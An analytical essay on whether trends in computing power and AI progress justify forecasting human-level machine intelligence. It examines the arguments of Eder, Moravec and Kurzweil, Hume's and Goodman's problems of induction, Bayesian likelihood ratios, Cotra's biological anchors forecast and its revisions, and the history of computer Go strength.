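# Whether trends in AI progress justify expecting intelligent machines

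## How an argument from a trend works

A trend argument predicts future machine intelligence from the past growth of something measurable. Machine intelligence here means a system that can do the range of intellectual work people do. For a long time forecasters measured computing power, the number of operations a machine can carry out per second. They now also use the amount of computation developers use to train a model, test scores, and the length of the tasks a model can complete. The argument has the same form and mostly the same weak points whichever measure it uses.

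It is an old form. *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, an online essay that complains about how little work people put into it, quotes versions from 1977, 1993 and 1994. The 1994 version, by a writer named Eder, is short enough to work through. Eder put the raw power of the human brain at about a million times that of the computers of the day, took computer capacity to double every two years or so, and expected computers as powerful as brains in about 40 years. The arithmetic is fine. If a quantity stands at x, has to reach a level L, and doubles every d years, then the wait is

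T = d × log₂(L / x).

A million is very nearly 2²⁰, so Eder needed twenty doublings of two years each, which gives a date of about 2034.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The record premise: computer capacity has doubled every two years or so up to now.
2. The continuation premise: it will go on doubling at that pace until it has grown a millionfold.
3. The link premise: a computer with the raw power of a brain will be intelligent, or will probably be.

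The conclusion is that machine intelligence will arrive, or will probably arrive, by about 2034.

Anyone with the figures can check the record premise. The continuation premise is a forecast, as careful users of it admit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the policy research organisation RAND, largely assumes that current trends in investment and improvement will continue. It adds that this is not certain, since a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could each end them.

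The link premise gets the least attention. Eder's passage gives it one clause, saying that computers are not very smart because the brain has so much more power. In the 1977 version, the roboticist Hans Moravec explicitly supposed that software would keep pace with hardware. *The weakest arguments* objects that forecasters rarely try to show why a computer with a brain's memory or speed would produce an intelligent program. One reader of the essay replied that if hardware had stayed at its 1970s level, even the best program for human-level intelligence might have been too demanding for anyone to run or experiment with. That seems right, but it shows only that better hardware is necessary for such a program, and Eder's argument needs it to be sufficient.

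If the link premise takes its strong form (reaching the level brings machine intelligence), then it and the continuation premise together entail the conclusion. The deduction doesn't need the record premise, which instead supports the continuation premise. A critic can therefore accept the whole record and still reject the conclusion, by doubting either that the growth will continue or that reaching the level would bring machine intelligence.

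Refuting the argument does not show that its conclusion is false, because machine intelligence might come by another route, such as a better algorithm on slower machines. Suppose someone thinks the trend has a 70% chance of continuing to the required level, and that reaching that level would then have a 50% chance of bringing machine intelligence. Their overall probability of machine intelligence should be at least 35%, the product of the two, because other routes could add to it.

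### Possible, some day, or by a date

People arguing from trends often shift between three conclusions: that machine intelligence is possible, that it will come some day, and that it will come by a given date. Each conclusion implies the ones before it but not the ones after it.

People who know the field distinguish between whether machines could outthink humans, how likely that is, and when it might happen. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts a conversation with the AI researcher David McAllester about the "singularity", by which the post means computers outthinking humans. McAllester thought it could happen within a couple of decades and was sure it would happen eventually, but he would not commit to a date. These views are consistent. *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay replying to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, likewise grants that people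 may have built superintelligent machines a century from now, and says only that this is less likely than enthusiasts suppose.

The claim that intelligent machines are possible hardly depends on a trend. It follows if brains are physical systems whose intellectual work a machine could in principle reproduce, and evidence of rising processor speeds will not persuade a reader who rejects that premise.

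The claim that machines will be intelligent "some day" doesn't depend on the pace of growth, but it does require that growth eventually reach the necessary level. A quantity can improve forever without reaching that level if it has a lower ceiling, for example by closing half of the remaining gap to the ceiling each year. A commenter on *The weakest arguments* argued that with any consistent improvement in hardware, exponential or not, machine intelligence is just a matter of time. Another replied that the visible universe probably does not hold enough computing power for the brute-force methods the first had in mind.

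Predicting a date also requires a growth rate, a number for the level machines must reach, and an estimate of how long intelligence takes to follow once they reach it. An error in any of these changes the date. If the brain has a thousand times more raw power than Eder supposed, machines need ten more doublings and the date slips by 20 years. If the doubling time is three years instead of two, the wait is 60 years instead of 40. Kurzweil allowed for a lag in Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine* (2008), predicting brain-level hardware for $1,000 around 2020 and most of the software by 2029.

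The predicted date also depends on the milestone chosen. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two descriptions sound similar.

Philosophers have dealt with the problem partly by hedging. According to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, one of Chalmers's premises is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", where defeaters are global catastrophes such as nuclear war. This is stronger than "some day" but weaker than a date, and it allows for exceptions, so a forecaster who quotes it in support of a particular year is adding a claim that Chalmers didn't make. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) accordingly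 sets out a scheme for classifying predictions before judging any of them.

### Why the past does not settle it

The step from the record premise to the continuation premise is inductive, because it goes from observed cases to cases nobody has observed yet. Unlike a deductive argument, it doesn't guarantee a true conclusion when its premises are true. Computing power could double on schedule for fifty years and stop in the fifty-first without any contradiction.

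David Hume described the general difficulty in 1739. Every inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot establish this assumption, because we can conceive of the course of nature changing. Experience cannot establish it either, since arguing that the future will keep resembling the past because it has so far takes the assumption for granted. Hume accepted that everyone still reasons from past to future, and has to.

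Hume's problem of induction applies as much to a forecaster who expects a rising curve to flatten as to one who extends it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about forecasts of levelling off, gives the airspeed record as an example of a real plateau. Propellers gave way to turbojets and those to later engines, each type improved until it reached its limits, and the record then stayed at about 3,500 km/h. Someone who cites this history to predict that AI will stall is also using induction, because they infer from the levelling off of past technologies that AI will level off too. Even someone who appeals to hard physical limits assumes that the laws of physics will hold next year. A sceptic who rejects forecasts because of Hume's problem would therefore also have to reject the forecast that little will change.

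Nelson Goodman added a second problem in the twentieth century. Even if past regularities carry over to the future, we still need to know which ones do. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time t and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is therefore both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after t.

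Different curves can fit the same data exactly and still give very different predictions. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), a critique of singularity arguments, discusses a projection to 2020 from a rate that had risen from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years. A straight line through those two values adds 38 every four years and reaches 154 after twelve more years. An exponential curve through the same values multiplies by 20 every four years and reaches 320,000 in the same time.

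Any run of measurements that has doubled on schedule up to today can be fitted exactly by a curve that goes flat tomorrow, another that goes flat in 2040, and another that speeds up. The most familiar alternative is the logistic curve, which starts almost like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. More data would rule out some of these curves, but others would always fit. People who forecast a plateau have the same problem, because data that fit one ceiling usually also fit another ten times as high.

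The points alone don't determine which curve to choose, so in practice people also rely on beliefs about how technologies develop. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls prominent debates about AI's future subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than objective ones about the technologies. That may be too strong. There is evidence about whether chip makers can keep shrinking transistors for another decade and whether investors have the money to keep doubling their spending, although it has to come from outside the curve.

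### "Extrapolation of graphs doesn't prove anything"

This objection heads a section of *Singularity Objections* (McCabe, 2008), a message that pairs common objections with replies. Thomas McCabe posted it on 29 January 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technologies. He signed it "Tom", but stray "[edit]" marks suggest that he pasted it from a wiki, so the wording may not be his alone. The message's examples of notoriously slow progress are chess programs and self-driving cars, and its reply is that most successful AI software goes by some other name. It does not mention Go, a board game at which programs stayed weak until the mid-2010s despite decades of faster hardware.

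The reply on graphs opens with a concession: there is no certain evidence that anyone will develop AI in the near future. It then leaves the graphs behind and describes ways in which more computing power could lead to intelligence:

- Researchers might scan a brain and simulate it. By some estimates, the message notes, the top supercomputers of 2008 already had enough processing power to match one, and a team had run one second of a simulation as complex as half a mouse brain.
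- They might extract algorithms from the brain and run them on ordinary computers, or learn enough about working memory to make themselves more intelligent.
- They might simulate evolution on a large enough scale to produce a mind that nobody designed or understood.

These arguments support the link premise, which Eder left in a "because" clause, and they are the best part of the reply. None of them is evidence that the growth will continue. McCabe states separately that the case does not depend on Kurzweil's graphs, but the reply still relies on an extrapolation, that brain-scale machines will become cheap and common "within a few decades". The reply begins by calling artificial intelligence likely in the near future but ends by claiming only that these factors make the issue worth attention. A neighbouring entry holds that the singularity would be a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands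 of years. Someone could accept both of these later claims and still deny that artificial intelligence is likely in the near future.

The objection that a trend proves nothing about the future is true if "prove" is meant in the mathematical sense, but then it is equally true of every forecast. If the objection means that a trend is no evidence at all, it needs an argument. By Bayes' rule, that argument would have to show that the trend is equally likely whether or not intelligent machines are coming.

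### Evidence without proof

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. To take account of a piece of evidence, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Suppose that, before considering the trend, someone gives a 20% chance to the claim that machine intelligence will arrive by a given date. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If the trend is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 0.75, and the probability to 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. The trend is evidence for the claim, since it more than doubles the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

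Counting cases gives the same answer. If the claim is true in 20 of 100 possible worlds, and the trend appears in 60% of those 20 and in 20% of the other 80, then the trend appears in 12 worlds where the claim is true and 16 where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 28 worlds with the trend, or 43%.

The result depends on the factor of three, which was assumed for the example. Because no probability exceeds 1, a factor of three requires that the trend have at most a one-in-three chance of appearing if the claim is false. That is hard to believe for computing power. Companies would have bought faster chips for accounts, games and weather forecasts whether or not machine intelligence was on its way, so decades of growth were likely in either case and the factor should be close to one. If it is exactly one, the 20% stays at 20%, and the objector is right that the graph adds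 nothing. A trend in something closer to intellectual work could justify a larger factor, provided that the trend would be unlikely if machine intelligence were not coming by the date.

One could estimate the factor from a track record of how often trends of this kind delivered what forecasters expected, but Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to calibrate a method. One could also estimate it from a causal account of why the measured quantity should produce intelligence, which is the link premise again. Sarma and colleagues note that the amount of computing power used in training, like the amount of similar inputs, does not uniquely determine what a system can do. For now the factor is mostly a matter of judgement, and two reasonable people may put it at 1.2 and at 5. If both started at 20%, they would end at 23% and 56%.

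Goodman's problem also applies here. We would expect the same record up to today whether the growth continues for twenty more years or stops after five. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore one, so the record doesn't change their relative odds.

Two mistakes inflate the result. The first is counting the trend twice. The 20% has to be a judgement that leaves the trend out, and few people who follow AI can supply one, since the trend is usually part of why they said 20% and not 5%. The second is automatically multiplying by three again for a second graph. This would take the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 69%, but it is valid only if the second trend is still three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, once the first is known. Chip speeds and the computing power that developers spend on training don't meet this condition, because faster chips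 help make larger training runs affordable.

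## Starting from computing power

Eder's version of the argument depends on a single estimate, that the brain had a million times the computing power of the computers of 1994. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil explained how they reached their own estimates, so other people can check them. Moravec put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Kurzweil at about 10¹⁶.

### Estimating what a brain does

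Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The calculation goes like this:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10⁷ detections per second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second.
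3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

The scaling in step 3 is the weakest part, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina. In the mid-1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose tenfold. An attempt in the early 1970s, which counted switching operations, gave 10¹². Moravec (2004) lists all three estimates in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

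The estimate also assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate one.

Moravec checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

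AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives his estimate as 10²⁶ calculations per second for all living people, or roughly 10¹⁶ each. In the book, Kurzweil scaled up from computer models of particular brain regions, much as Moravec had from the retina. He got between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ but chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious, which explains much of the difference between his estimate and Moravec's.

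Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is a hundred times Moravec's, so computers need about 6.6 more doublings (log₂ 100) to reach it. That takes 10 years if each doubling takes 1.5 years and 13 years if each takes two. Fast exponential growth therefore turns large errors about the brain into moderate errors about the date. If growth slows to one doubling every 3.5 years, the same disagreement shifts the date by 23 years.

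### From the estimate to a date

Moravec noted that the best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person, so he asked when $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He predicted that it would before 2030.

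By Moravec's figures, $1,000 bought a million instructions per second in 1990, so the computing power available at that price had to grow by a factor of 10⁸, or about 26.6 doublings, to match his estimate for the brain. He reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, those rates give 2043, 2030 and 2017. The choice of rate therefore moves the date by 26 years, about twice as much as the hundredfold disagreement about the brain does.

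Moravec had expected the hardware much sooner. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the brain and concluded that engineers could close the gap in ten years. By the mid-1980s he was predicting that a computer capable of 10¹³ operations per second would cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. His prediction moved later partly because he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, and partly because he was now considering what an ordinary buyer could afford rather than what an Apollo-scale project could build.

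Kurzweil required a hundred times more computing power than Moravec and still expected it sooner, for $1,000 around 2020. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. His other date, 2045, is for the "singularity", which he describes as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability. AI Impacts reconstructs the reasoning behind it:

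- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
- The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together.
- By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil counts only the last of these as the singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity, since matching human capacity would already be a large change.

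The 2045 date also requires much faster growth than the record showed. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, and fitting them into the roughly 13 years between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s would mean one doubling about every five months. In 2001, Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year. At that pace, the increase would take until the 2060s.

Kurzweil expected growth to speed up because of his "Law of Accelerating Returns". In a review for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle explained that, for Kurzweil, the law guaranteed that some other technology would take over when silicon chips reached their physical limit around 2020. Searle pointed out that Kurzweil had invented the law. Moravec's case for continued growth was more concrete. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, engineers had written that progress was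 about to end, and the industry had then solved the problems they listed.

### What came of the hardware forecasts

Supercomputers arrived roughly on Moravec's schedule. By 2004 several could do more than 10¹³ operations per second, and Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a Japanese supercomputer capable of 10¹⁷, which is a thousand times Moravec's figure for the brain and ten times Kurzweil's.

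Moravec's forecast for cheap machines was also close. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in October 2022 for $1,599, peaks at about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. For $1,000, that is about half of what Moravec forecast, with most of the decade still to go. The comparison is rough, because the card reaches its peak only on work that suits it and its price leaves out the rest of the computer it needs. By the same measure, Kurzweil's forecast of 10¹⁶ by 2020 was about 200 times too high. Alexander reports that the price of computing had lately been halving only every three or four years, far slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil had described.

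Machine intelligence did not arrive when the supercomputers passed the estimates of the brain's computing power. Unless both estimates were far too low, this refutes the strong form of the link premise, that reaching the brain's computing power is enough for machine intelligence. Moravec's view avoids this objection, because he had argued that researchers would make progress only once they could afford such power for everyday work. That premise is weaker, and it still needs some reason to think that researchers will develop the software once they have the hardware.

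### Whether software follows

Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". His best evidence was the field's slow start. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. More groups were sharing less funding, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars over long distances.

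Chess is a rough control because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the lean decades, and chess programs improved steadily while most of AI stalled. This is decent evidence that slow hardware was holding researchers back, but it doesn't show that hardware was the only obstacle. Moravec himself credited the progress in chess partly to "a handful of good ideas".

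John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, did not think hardware was the obstacle. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He said most researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come. He thought that if a program needed enormous computation to match a person, its designers probably didn't understand how to do the task efficiently. His examples were chess and the weakness of Go programs in 2007.

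If McCarthy was right, computers were powerful enough by 1977, and later growth in computing power doesn't help predict when intelligent machines will arrive. The AI machines of the 1970s ran at about 10⁶ instructions per second, so he and Moravec disagreed by a factor of a hundred million. McCarthy is hard to prove wrong, because there might be an efficient program that nobody has found. But a forecaster needs to know which programs people are likely to find, and the programs found so far have mostly needed more computing power.

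Kurzweil's position lies between the two. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a 2001 reply to a critic, he agreed that sufficient hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He planned to develop the software by copying the brain's methods. He said the speed, resolution and cost of brain scanning were improving exponentially, and expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound, and his software could pick out one speaker against background noise.

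In the same essay, Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of programmers doubles about every six years, while the hardware that a dollar buys doubles every year. Over thirty years, hardware would then improve a billionfold and programmers' productivity 32-fold, which makes the software problem look worse. Nobody knows whether 32-fold is enough, and we can't infer it from the growth in hardware. AI Impacts similarly complains that in the 2005 book Kurzweil argues that knowledge of the brain is growing fast, but never works out whether the software will be ready when the hardware is.

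The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized the argument in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). According to a summary by Proulx (2007), he objected that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity is coming, and that people who scanned a brain into a computer would still not understand human intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) that Kurzweil calls his scenario likely but never claims to have proved it.

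Goertzel is right that a forecast doesn't need a proof. But McDermott's point about scans still makes Kurzweil's forecast less likely, because Kurzweil planned to learn from the scans how intelligence works. A working copy of a brain might be intelligent even if nobody understood it, but the scan would have to capture everything the brain's intelligence depends on, and high resolution alone doesn't ensure that.

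Goertzel also criticised Kurzweil for giving dates without confidence intervals. The title of Kurzweil's 2006 talk, *Why We Can Be Confident of Turing Test Capable AI*, illustrates the problem, since it gives no degree of confidence. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power alone would justify a wide interval. A later report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put it between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. That range covers 13.3 doublings, which take about 13 years at one doubling a year and about 27 at one every two years.

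Goertzel thought Kurzweil had described one plausible route among several. He himself suggested putting learning programs into virtual worlds, for instance as talking parrots in Second Life, where thousands of users would teach them language.

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the software objection in more detail. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument that the software for human-level AI has to come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch, and that all three were unlikely by 2045. They argued that science advances irregularly and that a "complexity brake" slows it, because each discovery about the brain reveals further complications. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, whose flight can't be simulated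 from a complete diagram of their anatomy without knowing how the parts work together.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay of his and had not dealt with the arguments in his book. AI Impacts makes a better criticism, which is that they call progress "slow" and the goal "far" without giving numbers. Without measures of how fast brain science and AI research are moving and how far they have to go, we can't conclude from slow progress that they will miss a particular date.

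So far the third route, building something from scratch, has done best. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 to computing power and the building of giant data centres. This supports Moravec's link between hardware and ability and counts against Allen's brake, at least for this route. It does not support Kurzweil's plan to get the software from brain scans.

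### Biological anchors

A modern AI model takes far more computation to train than to run, so a supercomputer fast enough to run a brain-sized model may be far too slow to train one. This is another reason why the machines that passed Moravec's level didn't become intelligent. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built on this difference to forecast when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander's 2022 essay explains the steps of her forecast.

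Cotra started from Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, with a central value of 10¹⁵ operations per second. She assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution and raised this to 10¹⁶ for an artificial system, which happens to be Kurzweil's number. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six reference points, most of them from biology, and gave each a weight:

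| Reference point | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood: 10¹⁵ per second for about 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| A neural network that finds out within minutes how well it did | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| The same, within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| The human genome, treated as the network's adjustable numbers | 10³³ | 10% |
| A neural network that has to wait years to find out | 10³⁶ | 15% |
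| Evolution: 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ per second for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights, as Alexander lists them, add up to 90%. The highest estimate is about 10¹⁷ times the lowest. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so if a childhood's worth of computation were enough to train an intelligent machine, AI companies were close to using that much.

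Cotra next asked how quickly the required computation would come within reach:

- **Better algorithms** would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- **Cheaper hardware** would halve the price of computation every 2.5 years. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars.
- **Bigger budgets** would allow a single training run to cost a billion dollars by 2025, and spending would then double every two years.

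The date is when the falling cost of training meets the rising budget. Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The three growth rates are the trend argument's continuation premise, and the table is its link premise. She improved on Moravec and Kurzweil by giving probabilities and spreading them over several levels.

### Yudkowsky's objection

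Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the report in a 2021 essay that called estimates of this kind "the trick that never works". He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected someone to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will build spaceships. Because the moon travels through space, the scientist predicts spaceships for the year when ocean liners become as large as the moon. The prediction uses a real trend and a real measurement, but neither has anything to do with spaceflight.

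*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply, restates the objection in terms of errors. Someone who multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be wrong by a factor of about five, because some of the errors cancel. This works if every guess is roughly right. If one of them measures something irrelevant, the answer can be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with other irrelevant answers doesn't help. The reply's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematodes (tiny worms) account for more than 90% of the computation. According to the reply, there is no apparent reason why their nervous systems should bear on how hard it is to build an intelligent machine, and the anchor's inclusion is a reason to distrust the rest.

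Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the extreme anchors roughly cancel. The forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor that looks most sensible, a brain-sized network that learns over hours or days. That answers the complaint about nematodes, but the forecast then depends entirely on the assumption that a brain-sized network is the right target, which Yudkowsky rejected.

Yudkowsky also argued for earlier dates without relying on any anchor. He reasoned that either the existing approach to AI would succeed quickly, or it would be slow and people would look for a better one, and probably find it before the 2050s. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up well, although the speedup came from the existing approach.

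### Where the forecast went wrong

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. In 2025 John Crox compared an updated version of her model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, with data for 2020 to 2025 from the research organisation Epoch. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and hardware prices, but they had expected better algorithms to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was 3.0. Effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had assumed.

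In a simplified calculation, going from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to the middle anchor of 10³³ requires a ten-billion-fold increase. Starting in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches the anchor in 2038. (Cotra's own median was later because she also gave weight to higher anchors and expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.) Growth of 10.7-fold a year reaches it around 2030. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 2031.

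Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning plausibly that progress would be slower on a harder and less well-defined task. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where more remains to discover. Even without her adjustment, the study implied that efficiency improved only about 1.7-fold a year.

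Alexander had missed the problem when he tried to test the model in 2022. He changed the weights, the spending limit, economic growth and the halving times for algorithms and hardware all at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of the changes pushed the date earlier and others pushed it later, which hid how much the algorithm rate mattered and led him to conclude that the changes didn't do much. Changing one input at a time would have been more informative. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, had also criticised the model as overconfident because it treated such rates as fixed numbers when they were uncertain. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

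When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations and concludes that the method was sound apart from one or two bad inputs. The match is weaker evidence than he suggests, because what people expect in 2026 could be wrong, and the people he cites have seen the same growth figures that went into the corrected model.

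People also disagree about whether the model measures the right thing. Since 2024 developers have improved AI models by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, which adds nothing to the training total that Cotra tracked. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the new approach Yudkowsky predicted. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* disagrees, noting that GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier GPT generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter there replies that longer answers soon cost more than hiring a person, which would limit how far developers can push the method.

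## Computer Go, where faster machines stayed weak

For decades the board game Go looked like a counterexample to arguments from computing power. In November 2007 McCarthy wrote that Go programs were "very bad players, in spite of considerable effort", although programmers had put more effort into chess. He thought they were weak because researchers did not know how to program what people do, which is to divide a position into smaller ones, analyse each separately and then work out how they affect one another. Chess programs didn't do this either, but they made up for it with thousands or even millions of times as much computation. McCarthy called the weakness at Go "scandalous" and expected AI researchers to overcome it sooner or later.

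He had given much the same explanation 36 years earlier. McCarthy (1971), in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, reported that a program played the simple board game kalah better than any person, that the best chess program played at class C (a middling club player), and that the best Go program could not beat a novice. If computer speed doubled every two years, computers became about 260,000 times faster between the two articles. If that speedup couldn't produce a decent Go player, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that faster computers would produce an intelligent machine.

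The observation was already becoming outdated when McCarthy repeated it. Programmers had found a new method in 2006, and in 2016 a program beat one of the best players in the world. Whether Go counts against trend arguments therefore depends on why programs were weak for so long and what changed.

### Rules, ranks and handicaps

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A player usually wins by surrounding more territory than the opponent (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020, *The Game Is Not over Yet*). White gets a few points of compensation, the komi, for moving second. Much of the play is about whether groups can survive. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, or "eyes", is permanently safe because the opponent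 places one stone at a time and can't fill both at once.

Weaker amateur Go players have kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu as a player improves. Stronger amateurs have dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. When players are unequal, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board, and the number of these handicap stones measures the gap in strength. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts one amateur grade as one stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone, and treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur. On that scale, a 20-kyu player is 28 stones weaker than a top professional.

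### The record before 2006

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) charted the computer Go community's estimates of how strong past programs were. These estimates put programs at about 20 kyu in 1983. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go and supplied some of the estimates, warned that the early figures are poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments.

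Better evidence comes from a series of prizes. From 1985 to 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan held a yearly tournament for Go programs and had the winner play three trainee professionals, usually in their early teens and about as strong as 6-dan amateurs. A program won a prize by taking two of the three games at a set handicap, and the next prize required a smaller handicap. According to the list of matches on computer-go.info, Goliath won with 17 handicap stones in 1991, and HandTalk won with 15 and 13 in 1995 and 11 in 1997. No program ever won the nine-stone prize or the 40 million Taiwanese dollars offered for winning an even match.

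HandTalk's win in 1997 put it at about 6 kyu, 14 stones better than the programs of 1983. Go programs had improved by about a stone a year, but they started so far behind that they were still weak.

Go programs did far worse in other games from the same years. In August 1998 Martin Müller, a 6-dan amateur, gave The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won by six points. The program won that year's Ing tournament a few months later. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) judged most of its moves in the handicap game reasonable. Its main mistake was to fight a stronger player on even terms when it could have protected its enormous lead with slow, safe moves. The professional Janice Kim had already beaten HandTalk after giving it a similar handicap, probably in the 25-stone game that computer-go.info lists for July 1997.

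If a 6-dan player can give a program 29 stones and still win, the program's strength is about 24 kyu, much weaker than 6 kyu. The gap probably arises because a person who knows a program's habits can exploit them. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur who had spent many games studying HandTalk's weaknesses, gave it 17 stones and won, although he may have played a weaker commercial version. HandTalk was therefore 6 kyu against strangers but about 22 kyu against Gailly, so anyone plotting the strength of Go programs in the 1990s had to choose between figures about 16 stones apart.

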